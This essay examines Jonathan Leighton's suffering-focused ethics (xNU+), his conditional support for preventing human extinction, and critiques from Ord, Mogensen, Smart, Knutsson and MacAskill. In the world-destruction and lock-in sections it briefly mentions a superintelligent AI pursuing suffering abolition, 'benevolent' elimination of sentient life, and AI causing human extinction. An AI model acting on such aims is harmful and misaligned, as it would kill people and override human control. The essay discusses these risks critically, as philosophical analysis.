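# Jonathan Leighton on extinction risk and the prevention of extreme suffering

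## Who Leighton is and why he puts extreme suffering first

Jonathan Leighton writes about ethics and founded the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS), a Swiss-based think tank that also runs campaigns. He holds that preventing extreme suffering is the first ethical priority. He also wants humanity to have a future, but on the condition that people build it to prevent such suffering. This condition sets him apart from many who work to reduce the risk of human extinction.

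Leighton trained as a molecular biologist. In his first book, *The Battle for Compassion* (2011), he asked what matters, and in 2016 he founded OPIS to put his ideas into practice. Its early campaigns were about pain relief. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Jonathan Leighton*, a biographical page, OPIS helped organise an expert panel on access to morphine at the UN Human Rights Council in March 2018. In November 2020, OPIS published a policy paper on legal access to psilocybin, a psychedelic, for people with cluster headaches. These attacks are among the most painful medical conditions, and Leighton often uses them as an example. *The Tango of Ethics* (2023) sets out his theory at length. In Sentientism's *If you combine rationality and compassion you have the essence*, a podcast interview, he said his attention had since moved towards government because anyone who wants to influence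 future suffering on a large scale has to promote the ethical fundamentals as well as individual interventions.

### Terms, and why longtermists fear extinction

Leighton uses "extreme suffering" to mean suffering so intense that the one experiencing it finds it unbearable and would prefer not to exist. Suffering-focused ethics includes any moral view that gives special priority to preventing suffering, whether or not it also values other things. Negative utilitarianism, which has the simplest rule of these views, holds that the best action is the one that leads to the least suffering. Classical utilitarians instead seek the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering, so they accept offsetting, the idea that enough happiness, in the same or other beings, can make up for a given amount of suffering. Leighton calls his view xNU+, a form of negative utilitarianism that centres on extreme suffering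 and leaves room for the human wish to live and thrive.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Much of the work it has inspired concerns existential risk, which includes human extinction and the permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. Extinction risk is the risk that humanity, or all sentient life, ceases to exist. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, which a civilisation that survives and spreads could cause. Value lock-in occurs when one set of values controls the future for a very long time and can hardly be changed, for better or worse.

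Many longtermists rank extinction among the worst outcomes because of the number of people who might otherwise live. Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, cites an estimate of 10^28 expected future people, even on conservative assumptions. That is more than a billion billion for each person alive today. If their lives would on average be worth living, and if it is a loss when such lives never begin, then extinction is a far greater loss than the deaths it causes. It is also permanent, whereas the survivors of a lesser catastrophe could rebuild. To reach the same conclusion, anyone who expects some of those future lives to be terrible must also assume that the good lives can make up for the terrible ones, which Leighton denies.

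### From urgency to xNU+

In *Pragmatically reframing ethics*, Leighton starts from the idea that ethics is about finding where and how to act to improve the world, or at least keep it from getting worse. Nothing can get better or worse for a rock, so only the experiences of sentient beings matter in themselves. He uses "suffering" to mean an unpleasant experience that a being undergoes involuntarily and wants to end. A hard climb that someone has chosen may hurt, but it doesn't have the same ethical weight.

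From this definition he concludes that relieving suffering is more urgent than creating happiness. A person in agony needs relief, whereas a content person may enjoy a moment of bliss but does not need it, and a person who does not exist needs nothing. In the Sentientism interview he gave the extreme example of a barren planet in a distant solar system. Somebody elsewhere might long to fill it with life, but nobody on the planet lacks anything. Leighton does not conclude that happiness is worthless. He grants that it makes suffering easier to bear, and that people without joy can become frustrated, which is itself a form of suffering. Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), traces the modern form of the idea to Karl Popper, who wrote that suffering makes a direct moral appeal for help, while there is no similar call to make a contented man happier.

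Most people still feel some pull to fill the empty planet. Leighton attributes this to what the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls existence bias, the tendency of evolved minds to do almost anything to prolong their own existence. But evolutionary explanations can also work against Leighton. An animal can lose all its chances to reproduce in seconds but gains them only slowly, so natural selection would have made agony seem to matter more than bliss whether or not it does. The writer Aaron Bergman, who in 2025 defended the idea that some suffering cannot be offset by happiness, grants this objection some force. Neither side can settle whether suffering matters more than happiness by explaining where our intuitions come from.

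If the asymmetry holds, it is hard to justify offsetting one person's suffering with another's happiness, because the happiness does nothing to meet the sufferer's need. Adding the two into a single total hides that need. In a hypothetical case, a project would create 10 billion happy lives and 1 million lives of agony. If each happy life counts as 1 and each life of agony as −*a*, the total is 10,000,000,000 − 1,000,000*a*, which is positive as long as *a* is below 10,000. A classical utilitarian would therefore approve the project unless they thought one life of agony outweighed 10,000 happy lives. One who sets *a* at 15,000 would reject it, but would approve a larger project with 20 billion happy lives and the same million lives of agony.

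Leighton rejects the calculation itself rather than proposing a higher figure for *a*, because the 10 billion would miss nothing if they never existed, while each of the million would need relief that the others' happiness could not provide. He does think that some large comparisons are clear, such as whether to spread sentient life to other planets if this would bring significant amounts of extreme suffering.

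Leighton regards the separate, continuous self as an illusion, as Buddhists and the philosopher Derek Parfit did before him. So although this argument depends on whose happiness it is, he does not base it on the separateness of persons. On his view, extreme suffering is intolerable wherever it occurs, and not just for the particular body that undergoes it. A critic could reply that if the borders between people are unreal, your joy should compensate for my pain as well as my own later joy would. The reply fails only if later joy does not compensate for pain within a single life either. Leighton's account seems to imply this, because what counts is the sufferer's state at the time.

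He also denies that many small pains can add up to a great one. He argues that mild distress in many brains never becomes agony in one, just as climbing many small hills doesn't bring on the altitude sickness that a single Himalayan trek may cause. He admits that spending limited resources on the many who suffer moderately, rather than on the few who suffer terribly, is neither inherently rational nor necessarily irrational. He sees the choice as a search for balance in which some solutions will be arbitrary.

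The name xNU+ combines these commitments. The "x" stands for giving extreme suffering top priority and for holding that no number of trivial pains can matter as much. "N" is for negative, the older label for a focus on suffering. "U" is for utilitarianism, which OPIS accepts only in the narrow sense of having the most impact, without adding suffering and happiness together. The "+" stands for recognizing that people want happy and meaningful lives and recoil from causing direct harm. Leighton describes it as a kind of safeguard against doing harm or demanding asceticism.

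He places the "+" on a separate ethical level. He thinks the wish to thrive deserves respect, but he does not add it into a total where it could offset somebody's agony. Part of his reason is practical. In *From Ethics to Action*, a chapter of *The Tango of Ethics* that OPIS has put online, he argues that people become frustrated when their deep intuitions are treated with contempt, and may turn to conflict, which causes more suffering. He also accepts that any workable system has to respect such intuitions even when this leads to more extreme suffering, which is a large concession for a negative utilitarian. The concession makes the theory liveable but leaves it without a formula for how much agony to allow out of respect for the wish to thrive, and Leighton does not claim to have one. His underlying commitment, stated in the same chapter, is that "existence does not justify extreme suffering".

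Leighton argues all this without using the words "ought" and "should". He thinks that people who use them may be expressing a feeling, trying to persuade, applying the rules of a particular theory or pointing to the most reasonable course, and that it helps to say which. He rejects moral realism, the view that there are moral facts which hold whatever anyone thinks or feels. He still makes judgements about states, holding that agony is bad for whoever experiences it and that a world with less suffering is better, other things being equal. He considers judgements about actions less secure, because nobody can foresee all the consequences.

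Leighton's use of the phrase "objectively better" may bring back some of the realism he has given up. To answer this objection, he would have to appeal to rationality and compassion. Someone who sees through the illusion of the separate self has the same reason to relieve another's pain as to relieve their own. For someone who keeps the ordinary view of the self, the argument relies mainly on compassion, so Leighton has less to offer a reader who feels none.

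### Is there a point beyond which nothing compensates?

Ord sorts negative utilitarians by the weight they give to happiness. Some give it none, some use it only to break ties, and some count it for less than suffering. Leighton is closest to a fourth position, lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, which counts both happiness and suffering but holds that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering beyond a certain point. Ord had the philosopher David Pearce in mind when he discussed this position. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* lists a chapter of Leighton's *The Battle for Compassion* among the defences of similar views, so Ord's objection applies to Leighton as someone who holds a related view.

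This is a serious objection. If pains form a long series from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next and only finitely many times as bad as the one below it, then agony is only finitely many times as bad as a pinprick. With 100 steps, say, and each pain 1.5 times as bad as the one below it, the agony is about 4 × 10^17 times as bad as a pinprick. Ord applies the same reasoning to numbers of people, going from a million pinpricks down to one. Happiness can surely outweigh a single pinprick; he suggests a happy year. And if happiness can grow by small steps without limit, some amount of it will outweigh a million people in agony.

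Anyone who wants to keep the threshold has to reject some step in this chain. Either two almost identical pains differ infinitely in badness, or at some number of pinpricks one more makes things infinitely worse, or there is some tiny amount of value that no extra happiness could supply. Each of these looks arbitrary. The first, for example, implies that no amount of joy could make up for one pain, even though a finite amount makes up for another that the sufferer can hardly tell from it.

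Leighton answers that suffering has a tipping point, the intensity at which the sufferer would rather end their life than go on. At that point, the pain has overwhelmed even existence bias. This change is real, so philosophers don't have to stipulate a threshold. A gradual rise in pain can suddenly change what someone wants, much as a slowly increasing load eventually breaks a beam.

Still, this answer only addresses where a threshold might lie. It doesn't explain why the badness should become infinite there, when a person just short of it suffers almost as much. The altitude comparison supports the claim that many small pains don't add up to a great one, but it has the same limit, because altitude sickness itself comes in degrees. Leighton's proposals for measurement show how rough the line is in practice. He would count Days Lived with Extreme Suffering from about 9 on a scale of 10, and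 elsewhere he suggests fixing 10 as the level at which a person would choose to die. These conventions are sensible for a health ministry, but they can't justify treating suffering above the line as infinitely bad and suffering below it as only finitely bad.

Leighton can also reject Ord's scale altogether. If happiness and suffering are never added together, the step from a pinprick to a happy year fails. Ord's second objection applies to people who take this view and use happiness only to break ties. He says they would have to wreck a utopia to prevent someone in it from pricking a thumb on a rose thorn. Leighton avoids this because the "x" keeps pinpricks out of the top priority and the "+" protects the inhabitants' good lives. But he must then rely on intuition, not a rule, to decide when a minor pain is acceptable for the sake of joy.

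Ord's favourite objection is that people trade suffering for happiness all the time, and a theory that condemns trades which leave everyone better off by their own lights seems to work against the people it is meant to help. Leighton's definition answers this for chosen hardships, since it doesn't count what people willingly accept as suffering. The hard case is someone who agrees in advance to an hour of agony for a great reward and, once it begins, would do anything to make it stop. Ord judges the trade by the person's whole life, while Leighton judges it by that hour, and I doubt either could persuade the other unless they first agreed on which to judge by.

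Bergman tries to make the threshold look less abrupt. He first argues that utilitarianism itself does not imply offsetting. A person can judge acts by their consequences, count everyone's welfare equally and try to maximize the total, yet still deny that welfare behaves like ordinary numbers. It might instead be ordered like words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. He then suggests that the happiness needed to make up for a pain grows without limit as the pain approaches the threshold. As a simple invented example, if the threshold is 1 and a pain of strength *s* requires 1/(1 − *s*) happy lives, a pain of 0.9 requires 10 lives, one of 0.9999 requires 10,000, and at 1 no number is enough.

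The curve removes the sudden jump from pains that a modest amount of happiness can outweigh to pains that no amount can. Ord's problem remains, because any finite series of worsening pains still has a last one that a finite amount of happiness can outweigh, followed by one that no finite amount can. Bergman accepts that the threshold's exact location is somewhat arbitrary, and he is unsure whether a microsecond of agony would cross it. He argues more convincingly that someone who demands an unimaginably large number of happy lives to outweigh one hour of cluster headache is closer in practice to Leighton than to a utilitarian who would accept a single happy month.

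Bergman uses a thought experiment to support the claim that some suffering cannot be compensated for. A perfectly informed, self-interested being will live through every life in the world, one after another. Would it accept 70 years of the worst conceivable torture in return for any amount of happiness afterwards? Bergman would refuse, though he presents this as an appeal to intuition, not a proof.

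Mogensen reaches a similar conclusion without asking anyone to imagine being tortured. He explores the view but does not endorse it, and he considers whole lives rather than moments, as Leighton does. His argument has two main premises. The first is that some number of tortured lives, such as ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. The second is that enough of these slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones.

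Under some standard assumptions about ranking populations, the first premise extends to a single tortured life. If one tortured life were no worse than 1,000 slightly bad ones, then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than 10 trillion slightly bad ones, which the premise rules out. Adding enough slightly bad lives to any number of excellent ones makes the combined population worse than nothing. Replacing all the slightly bad lives with one tortured life makes it worse still. So no number of excellent lives makes up for the one tortured life.

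This means that those who reject the threshold also have something to explain. Readers who follow Ord's chain of small steps will deny the first premise, so they must accept that enough barely bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of torture. Anyone who denies the second premise must hold that some lives are so good that they justify any number of slightly bad ones. Keeping both premises is also a problem, and Mogensen considers it the greatest one, because the conclusion appears to make the extinction of all sentient life desirable.

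## Why he supports preventing extinction only on conditions

Leighton accepts much of the reasoning that leads to this conclusion. He thinks that non-existence harms no one and that some futures would be worse than non-existence, but he does not want humanity to end. He considers it reasonable to try to preserve a future only if it "encodes and reflects" the principle of preventing extreme suffering.

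*The Tango of Ethics* has a section titled "Reducing existential risk: an intuition with conditions". The word "intuition" fits Leighton's view in *Pragmatically reframing ethics*, where he denies any inherent urgency to extend existence, except where failing to do so would create suffering.

Leighton still has reasons to prevent extinction. Living people don't want to die in a catastrophe, and many of the events that could wipe out humanity would cause widespread suffering whether or not anyone survived. Preventing a nuclear war therefore serves his first priority even if we ignore the loss of future generations. But this reason concerns only how humanity might die out. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, observes that someone can think the process of dying out is bad because of the suffering in it, and see nothing bad in being extinct.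 Leighton would need a different objection to an extinction in which everyone died painlessly in their sleep.

He finds a reason to prevent extinction in people's wish to thrive and to see sentient life continue. He was also hopeful in the Sentientism interview, saying that people could keep existing and create a flourishing future if they used technology correctly. He added that only humans can do anything about the suffering of wild animals, which would still face hunger, disease and predation if humanity disappeared. Even a strict negative utilitarian could accept this argument for survival if they expected humans to relieve more suffering than humans cause.

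Leighton sees the same tension in Parfit, who wrote that our successors might create worlds that would give everyone reasons to be glad the universe exists, "though failing to justify past suffering". Leighton reads Parfit as torn between the significance of suffering and the hope for a flourishing future. The passage suits Leighton's view because it separates being glad that the universe exists from believing that its joys make up for its agonies. But Parfit includes those who suffered most among the people with reasons to be glad. Leighton can hardly agree, since he judges agony by the sufferer's state at the time, and a person under torture would rather not exist.

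### Ranking three futures

Three simplified futures make it easier to compare Leighton's position with rival views. In the first, all sentient life ends painlessly. In the second, people live on with ordinary troubles but without extreme suffering. In the third, a large civilisation survives with extreme suffering entrenched in it.

| View | Order, from best to worst | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
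| Classical utilitarianism | Survival without extreme suffering ranks above extinction; entrenched suffering can rank anywhere | The sum of happiness minus suffering |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | Extinction, survival without extreme suffering, entrenched suffering | The amount of suffering |
| xNU+ | Survival without extreme suffering, extinction, entrenched suffering | Extreme suffering first, then the wish to live |

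Suppose the civilisation without extreme suffering contains 10 billion lives worth 1 each, and the one with entrenched suffering contains 1 trillion such lives and 1 billion lives of agony. If each life of agony counts as −100, the second civilisation scores 900 billion. A classical utilitarian would then prefer it to the first, which scores 10 billion, and would prefer either to extinction, which scores 0. If each life of agony counts as −2,000, the second civilisation scores −1 trillion, and a classical utilitarian would prefer extinction to it.

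So classical utilitarians can also favour extinction, and their answer depends on rough judgements about how well lives go. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, cites ratings of the lives of American farm animals, on a scale from −10 to 10, by the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare specialist Sara Shields. Norwood gave caged laying hens −8 and Shields gave them −7, but for chickens raised for meat, Norwood gave 3 and Shields gave −8. Since two specialists can disagree about whether a familiar animal's life is worth living, nobody can be confident about the total welfare of a distant civilisation.

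A strict negative utilitarian ranks extinction first because even a good future contains some suffering, whereas Leighton ranks the good future first. Neither extinction nor the good future contains extreme suffering, so the "x" in xNU+ does not distinguish between them. The good future does contain more ordinary suffering. If that were the only difference, he would favour extinction, since he holds that less suffering is better when all else is equal. But only the good future satisfies people's wish to live, which he takes into account through the "+".

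He can rank entrenched suffering last with more confidence, because he denies that the happy lives in such a civilisation make up for the agony. The cases in between are difficult. A world of 10 billion people might work hard to prevent extreme suffering and still fail one person in a million. That would leave 10,000 people in agony, and if no amount of happiness can outweigh their suffering, the "x" on its own favours extinction.

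Leighton's wording can be read as allowing some extreme suffering. A future can encode and reflect the prevention of extreme suffering without fully achieving it, much as a country can be committed to preventing murder and still have murders. On this reading, his condition concerns a civilisation's values and institutions, and the world with 10,000 victims could meet it. He does not say how many victims would be too many to meet it. He leaves that to intuition, as he does most choices between different numbers of people and intensities of suffering.

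This gap matters more because nobody working to prevent extinction can know which future will follow, and some chance of entrenched suffering always remains. If preventing extreme suffering took absolute priority, even a small chance of it would be a decisive reason against survival. Leighton avoids this conclusion by giving weight to the wish to live, but he does not say how large a risk that wish can justify. Knutsson's 2025 paper offers a practical rule, which is to prevent extinction by means that also reduce the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least don't increase it.

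### Antinatalism

Antinatalists hold that it is better not to bring new people into existence. As Roberts (2025) describes the view in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, human extinction is morally better than humans surviving for a very long time, even if the additional people would have been happy and would have made nobody else worse off.

David Benatar, the best-known defender of antinatalism, argues for it in *Why it is better never to come into existence*. He holds that pain is bad and pleasure is good for anyone who exists. If a person never exists, he says, the absence of their pain is good even though nobody experiences it, but the absence of their pleasure is not bad, because nobody is deprived of it. He concludes that existence has no net advantage over non-existence.

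Leighton's asymmetry is similar, but he bases it on urgency, so he doesn't need the claim that the absence of pain is good even when nobody benefits from it. His conclusion about having children is narrower. He says intentionally creating a being who will definitely experience extreme suffering could be considered uncompassionate and even cruel.

Few parents are in that position, since they face a risk and not a certainty. But for humanity as a whole, the risk becomes a near certainty. If each new person had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of experiencing extreme suffering, the chance that 10,000 new people would all escape it would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Anyone who helps humanity to continue is thus almost certain to help bring such a person into existence. Leighton can reply that nobody chooses the victim and that a better society could lower the risk. He still has to explain why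 humanity may accept this near certainty when he would call a parent cruel for accepting it.

In the Sentientism interview, he called the antinatalist doubt about existence "an entirely valid perspective" and said that nobody who understood how much suffering the world contains would willingly have created it. But people already exist, so he thinks the useful question is what they can reasonably do now. He said the doubt does not create "any kind of obligation to take destructive steps".

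Roberts shows that if the better outcome always determines the right choice, and extinction is the better outcome, then choosing extinction is obligatory and choosing survival is wrong. Leighton has to reject this conclusion, and he can because he regards judgements about actions as less secure than judgements about states, and he avoids the language of obligation altogether.

Rejecting obligations in the traditional moral sense helps Leighton less than it seems to. It removes any obligation to destroy the world, but also any obligation to relieve a person in agony. Leighton does say that an action that leads to less suffering improves the world, all else being equal, and that such an action is rational. An antinatalist could use those terms to ask whether a painless extinction would be a rational improvement. To say no, Leighton has to show that all else is not equal.

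His view of other animals is closer to the antinatalists'. In *Pragmatically reframing ethics*, he argues that human intuitions about life constrain us less here, so we can aim more directly at preventing animals' suffering and the existence of future animals that would suffer intensely. In the interview, he listed contraception among the ways to help wild animals. If humans and other animals suffer alike, the difference in treatment must come from humans' strong wishes about the future of their kind, and from the need to negotiate with humans when making decisions about them.

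### The world-destruction objection

The best-known objection to negative utilitarianism is that it seems to favour painlessly killing everyone. The philosopher R. N. (Ninian) Smart made this objection in a 1958 article, where he imagined a "benevolent world-exploder" who could end humanity's suffering by ending humanity. Since any human future will contain some suffering, someone who only wants to minimise suffering would have to approve. Smart asked ironically whether the exploder would be the saviour of mankind and of the animals too.

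The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had made a similar argument three years earlier. According to Knutsson's history of the objection, Hedenius raised it against his own theory, on which good things cannot counterbalance some evils. That theory is closer to Leighton's view than the one Smart attacked, which counts even mild and brief pains. Hedenius's version is harder for Leighton to avoid because the real world contains evils that Leighton thinks nothing can counterbalance.

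Neither man was writing about Leighton. Nor was Ord, who wrote that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means". Knutsson points out that such phrases depict the negative utilitarian as a dangerous fanatic, which goes beyond the complaint that negative utilitarians give too much weight to suffering.

Some critics worry that people who want to end suffering by any means could try to use biological weapons or advanced AI to end humanity. The philosopher John Leslie included negative utilitarianism in a 1996 list of "risks from philosophy" that could contribute to extinction. David Pearce, who is himself part of the movement to abolish suffering, describes a superintelligent AI with that aim as a potential existential risk in *Avoiding Ethical Catastrophes* (2026). Leighton and David Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*,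 list the "benevolent" elimination of sentient life among the dangers of misaligned AI, so Leighton doesn't regard it as a success.

Leighton acknowledges that negative utilitarianism could in theory lead to drastic consequences if someone interpreted it radically and applied it short-sightedly. Such a danger is not evidence that an idea is false, and classical utilitarians would not give up their theory because a murderer had misused it. But Leighton judges ideas partly by their impact, so he has more reason than most philosophers to care how readers might apply his.

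Negative utilitarians also reply, on practical grounds, that trying to kill everyone would probably increase suffering. An attempt could fail and leave survivors in misery. If it killed only humans, more wild animals could live and suffer, with nobody to help them. Even if it killed all sentient life on Earth, animals capable of suffering could evolve again. Knutsson considers AI one of the more feasible ways to cause human extinction, but an AI that killed humanity might go on to create far more sentient beings as it spread through space. He also notes considerations on the other side, such as the suffering humans might spread beyond Earth if they survived.

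These considerations give anyone who wants to destroy the world good reason not to try. But they don't answer Smart's objection, because his example assumes that the plan will work. A negative utilitarian who relies on them has to admit that killing everyone would be right if the facts were different.

### The parallel problem for classical utilitarians

Knutsson's main reply is that classical utilitarians are in no better position. He considers someone who could kill every sentient being on Earth and replace them with new beings whose total well-being would be slightly greater. If no better option is available, a classical utilitarian must say this person would be right to kill everyone. This holds even if the victims live in a paradise without suffering. The philosopher Dale Jamieson described a version of this problem in 1984. Academic writers have rarely mentioned it since, but they have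 continued to cite the objection to negative utilitarianism.

A classical utilitarian must sometimes approve a massacre that a negative utilitarian would forbid. Suppose a population with 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering could be killed and replaced by one with 200 and 40. Net happiness would rise from 80 to 160, so a classical utilitarian would favour the replacement. A negative utilitarian would oppose it because suffering would double.

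AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. If AI systems could feel much more pleasure than humans and exist in much larger numbers, maximising total well-being could mean replacing humans with them. The essay discusses a compromise in which such systems would get 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. Its case against utilitarians at AI companies is weaker than its case against utilitarianism itself, since it concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction. But it shows that replacement is no longer only an academic example.

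Knutsson goes further and argues that killing everyone to reduce suffering is less objectionable than killing everyone to create more happiness. He compares the first to putting an injured animal out of its misery, or to a police officer shooting someone about to commit murder. Neither comparison fits very well, because the animal benefits from its death and the would-be murderer is a threat, while most of those killed would be neither suffering unbearably nor threatening anyone.

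His central argument doesn't depend on these comparisons. It shows that classical utilitarians can't cite world destruction as a reason to prefer their theory unless they also explain why replacement is less troubling. It doesn't help negative utilitarians against someone who thinks people have a right not to be killed, because that person can reject both world destruction and replacement.

### Is the "+" a principle or a concession?

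Leighton's own answer to the world-exploder is the "+", which he describes as, in a sense, a deontological safeguard. Such a safeguard limits causing harm even when the harm would lead to a better result, so it would rule out killing billions of people who want to live. But he also says that respect for human intuitions is needed to make the framework "viable and acceptable". This practical justification is a much weaker answer to Smart.

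Leighton's practical worry is that frustrated people may turn to conflict. This is a good reason not to campaign for extinction, but it doesn't count against a secret, instant and painless extinction, since nobody would be left to feel frustrated. If he respects the wish to live only because ignoring it causes suffering, that respect gives him no reason to oppose such an extinction either.

Knutsson finds a similar weakness in the reply that utilitarians should follow ordinary moral rules because this usually has the best results. Someone who accepts this reply may be very unlikely to kill everyone, but still has to say that the killing would be right if it had the best results. The results might even be best if a few powerful people, such as presidents or dictators, were prepared to do it in special circumstances.

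Smart anticipated this difficulty. Popper had combined his concern for suffering with principles of toleration and resistance to tyranny, and Smart argued that anyone who took negative utilitarianism seriously would let it override them. His brother J. J. C. Smart (1989), in *Negative utilitarianism*, thought that a charitable reader should not take Popper to be a negative utilitarian in this sense. Leighton could ask to be read in the same way. If the wish to live has moral weight of its own, preventing suffering does not automatically override it, and the world-exploder is no longer justified.

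He would then have to accept that his theory is no longer purely negative. A commenter on an online notice of *The Battle for Compassion* objected to his earlier version, "negative utilitarianism plus", on the grounds that a theory with any positive values isn't negative utilitarianism. This is a rare criticism of Leighton's own view, and he can concede it without much loss. *Are some controversial views in bioethics Juvenalian satire without irony?* shows the drawback of keeping the theory purely negative. Its author, who has had some sympathy for negative utilitarianism, treats antinatalism and extinctionism as the logical conclusions of that theory, since suffering will exist as long as sentient beings do.

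Leighton's discussion of animal experiments makes it harder to read the "+" as a firm principle. He would refuse such experiments unless an objective analysis showed they would clearly reduce extreme suffering, so he allows exceptions to the protection. He also suggests that respecting individual animals' lives more strictly may lead to less extreme suffering in the long run, which is again a practical reason. He doesn't say a similar analysis could justify killing unwilling humans, but he gives no principle that would rule it out.

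A firm principle against causing harm would serve him better, because it would also make his conditional support for survival more coherent. He could refuse to help preserve a civilisation with entrenched extreme suffering, and work to change it, without being willing to kill the people in it. This position requires a moral difference between destroying a civilisation and declining to preserve it. He can draw that distinction if he accepts a real limit on causing harm, but not if he judges acts only by their results.

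Leighton would still have to explain why the wish to live deserves this protection when he attributes so much of it to existence bias. He could say that a wish matters because somebody has it, whatever its evolutionary origin, just as pain matters even though it evolved too. But then frustrating a wish would be bad even when nobody feels the frustration, as when someone who wants to live dies painlessly in their sleep. Leighton would have to revise his starting point that only experiences matter in themselves.

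## Where he parts from longtermists on what to do first

Leighton's condition on survival affects what he wants people to work on now. In December 2022 he responded to *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill's case for longtermism, published earlier that year. Both men care about people who will live centuries from now, want to avoid a global catastrophe, and fear that a bad set of values could become permanent. They disagree about how much effort should go into keeping humanity alive and whether anyone should try to settle humanity's values soon.

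MacAskill starts from the vast number of people who may yet live, and argues that we can affect how well their lives go. If civilisation lasts and improves, everyone could live better than the best-off people do now. Extinction would prevent all of this and a lasting tyranny would prevent most of it, so much of his book is about values. He calls the British antislavery movement a historical accident, which implies that slavery could have lasted much longer.

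He opposes locking in any era's values, including our own. People who fixed their values for good a century ago would have got many things wrong, and he sees no reason to think the present is an exception. He would rather let humanity reflect, for centuries if need be. He also has practical reasons. Anyone who tried to fix values by building them into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, might permanently lose control of the system. And if the great powers openly gave up on lock-in, none of them would have to neglect safety or use force to lock in its own values first.

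### Has survival crowded out suffering?

Leighton was writing for effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of them are longtermists. He grants that they support a lot of work that relieves suffering, such as malaria prevention, therapy for depression and campaigns against factory farming. But existential risk and AI safety have become their most prominent causes, and he believes this has drawn concern away from suffering, both now and in the long term.

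Pain relief for humans, the subject of OPIS's early campaigns, remains neglected. Leighton suggests some reasons. The obstacles are often legal, so success is uncertain and hard to demonstrate. The same money may prevent more suffering among animals. And comparing the relief of agony with saving lives requires a common measure of value, an assumption he considers questionable. He offers this as a judgement about the movement, gives no figures on spending, and says only that there may be an imbalance.

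Leighton doesn't object to putting future people first if that leads to less suffering overall, but he criticizes much longtermist work for aiming at the survival of the species, which does not by itself reduce suffering. He also wants longtermists to do more than prevent s-risks. A thousand people in agony would be a tiny fraction of a galactic population, but he argues that each would need relief as urgently as any victim of an astronomical catastrophe.

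MacAskill opens his book by asking readers to imagine living through every human life so far, one after another. Leighton thinks the description reads like a rollercoaster ride. He says countless lives would contain torture, and anyone reliving them would scream for the experiment to end. MacAskill does mention disease and slavery. Leighton's correction is still fair, because someone who also had to live every future life would want people today to prevent torture as well as extinction. But it doesn't follow that the torture outweighs everything else, because MacAskill could judge the series of lives as a whole, as Ord judges a single life, rather than by its worst hours.

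### What happens if only one risk falls

An example with invented numbers shows why the choice of priority matters. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of extinction and, if it survives, a 30% chance of a future with entrenched extreme suffering. The overall chance of such a future is then 80% × 30%, or 24%.

| Action | Extinction | Entrenched suffering | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 24% | 56% |
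| Halve the extinction risk | 10% | 27% | 63% |
| Halve the 30% chance | 20% | 12% | 68% |
| Do both | 10% | 13.5% | 76.5% |

Halving the extinction risk makes a good future more likely, but it also raises the chance of entrenched suffering from 24% to 27%. Of the 10 percentage points by which the extinction risk falls, 7 go to good futures and 3 to terrible ones. Leighton ranks a good future above extinction and extinction above entrenched suffering, but he can't decide from this ranking alone whether the trade-off is worth making. Halving the 30% chance of entrenched suffering if humanity survives avoids this problem, because it makes the terrible future less likely and the good one more likely without changing the extinction risk.

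This comparison assumes that both risks are equally easy to halve. If the same effort could only lower the 30% to 29%, the chance of entrenched suffering would fall to 23.2% and the chance of a good future would rise to only 56.8%. A longtermist would then have good reason to work on extinction, though Leighton could still ask for some work on values alongside it. To halve the extinction risk without making entrenched suffering more likely, the 30% would also have to fall to about 26.7%.

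The two risks may not be independent either. Better relations between the great powers could reduce both. Worldwide surveillance to catch makers of biological weapons could prevent extinction but also help a dictator stay in power. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) discusses another connection, which he credits to Philip Trammell. A world that only just escapes extinction is more likely than others to be badly coordinated or poorly governed, so its future will probably be worse than average. If the 10% of worlds saved in the example had a 50% chance of entrenched suffering instead of 30%, the overall chance would rise to 29%.

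### Why trust anyone to entrench values early?

Leighton doubts that humanity has centuries to reflect on its values. A totalitarian government could use AI to make its rule permanent, and he can imagine this happening in Russia, China or, if things got worse there, the United States. Even a partial lock-in could be hard to escape. By the time people agreed on a precise set of values, it might be too late to put them into practice.

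He also thinks we already know the core values: extreme suffering is terrible whoever undergoes it; people have physical and emotional needs, and blissful experiences make their lives feel worthwhile; causing harm, even for a better overall outcome, conflicts with strong intuitions; and cooperation usually serves everyone better than confrontation. MacAskill lists the moral status of artificial beings among the unsolved questions, which puzzles Leighton, because on his view any being that can suffer deserves concern. He accepts MacAskill's suggestion that longtermists promote general principles such as the Golden Rule, but would extend that rule to all sentient beings and rank their claims by how urgently we would want to be rescued if we were in their place.

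But supporters of past moral orders were also confident that they knew the core values. If flawed values are the danger, Leighton has to explain why his generation should be trusted to entrench its own. He answers that these principles are robust enough to make an early start low-risk, and that waiting is also risky because a government that wants permanent power will not wait for philosophers to finish.

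He could strengthen this answer by pointing out that his first priority requires less to go right than entrenching an ideal society does. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse suggest that the value of the future may be the product of how well humanity does on several separate challenges. A civilisation that achieved half of what was possible on each of five challenges would then reach only about 3% of the best possible value. On this view, entrenching an ideal society would require getting nearly everything right. Leighton's first priority is a minimum standard, which a society could meet while making many other mistakes.

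MacAskill explains the risk of early entrenchment in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the last essay of the series. People or AI systems that reason about ethics in a somewhat mistaken way may notice their errors and eventually reach the right view, but those with a somewhat mistaken moral view will more likely try to preserve it. He therefore considers good methods of reflection a broader target than good values. The argument also applies to compassionate values if they contain an error.

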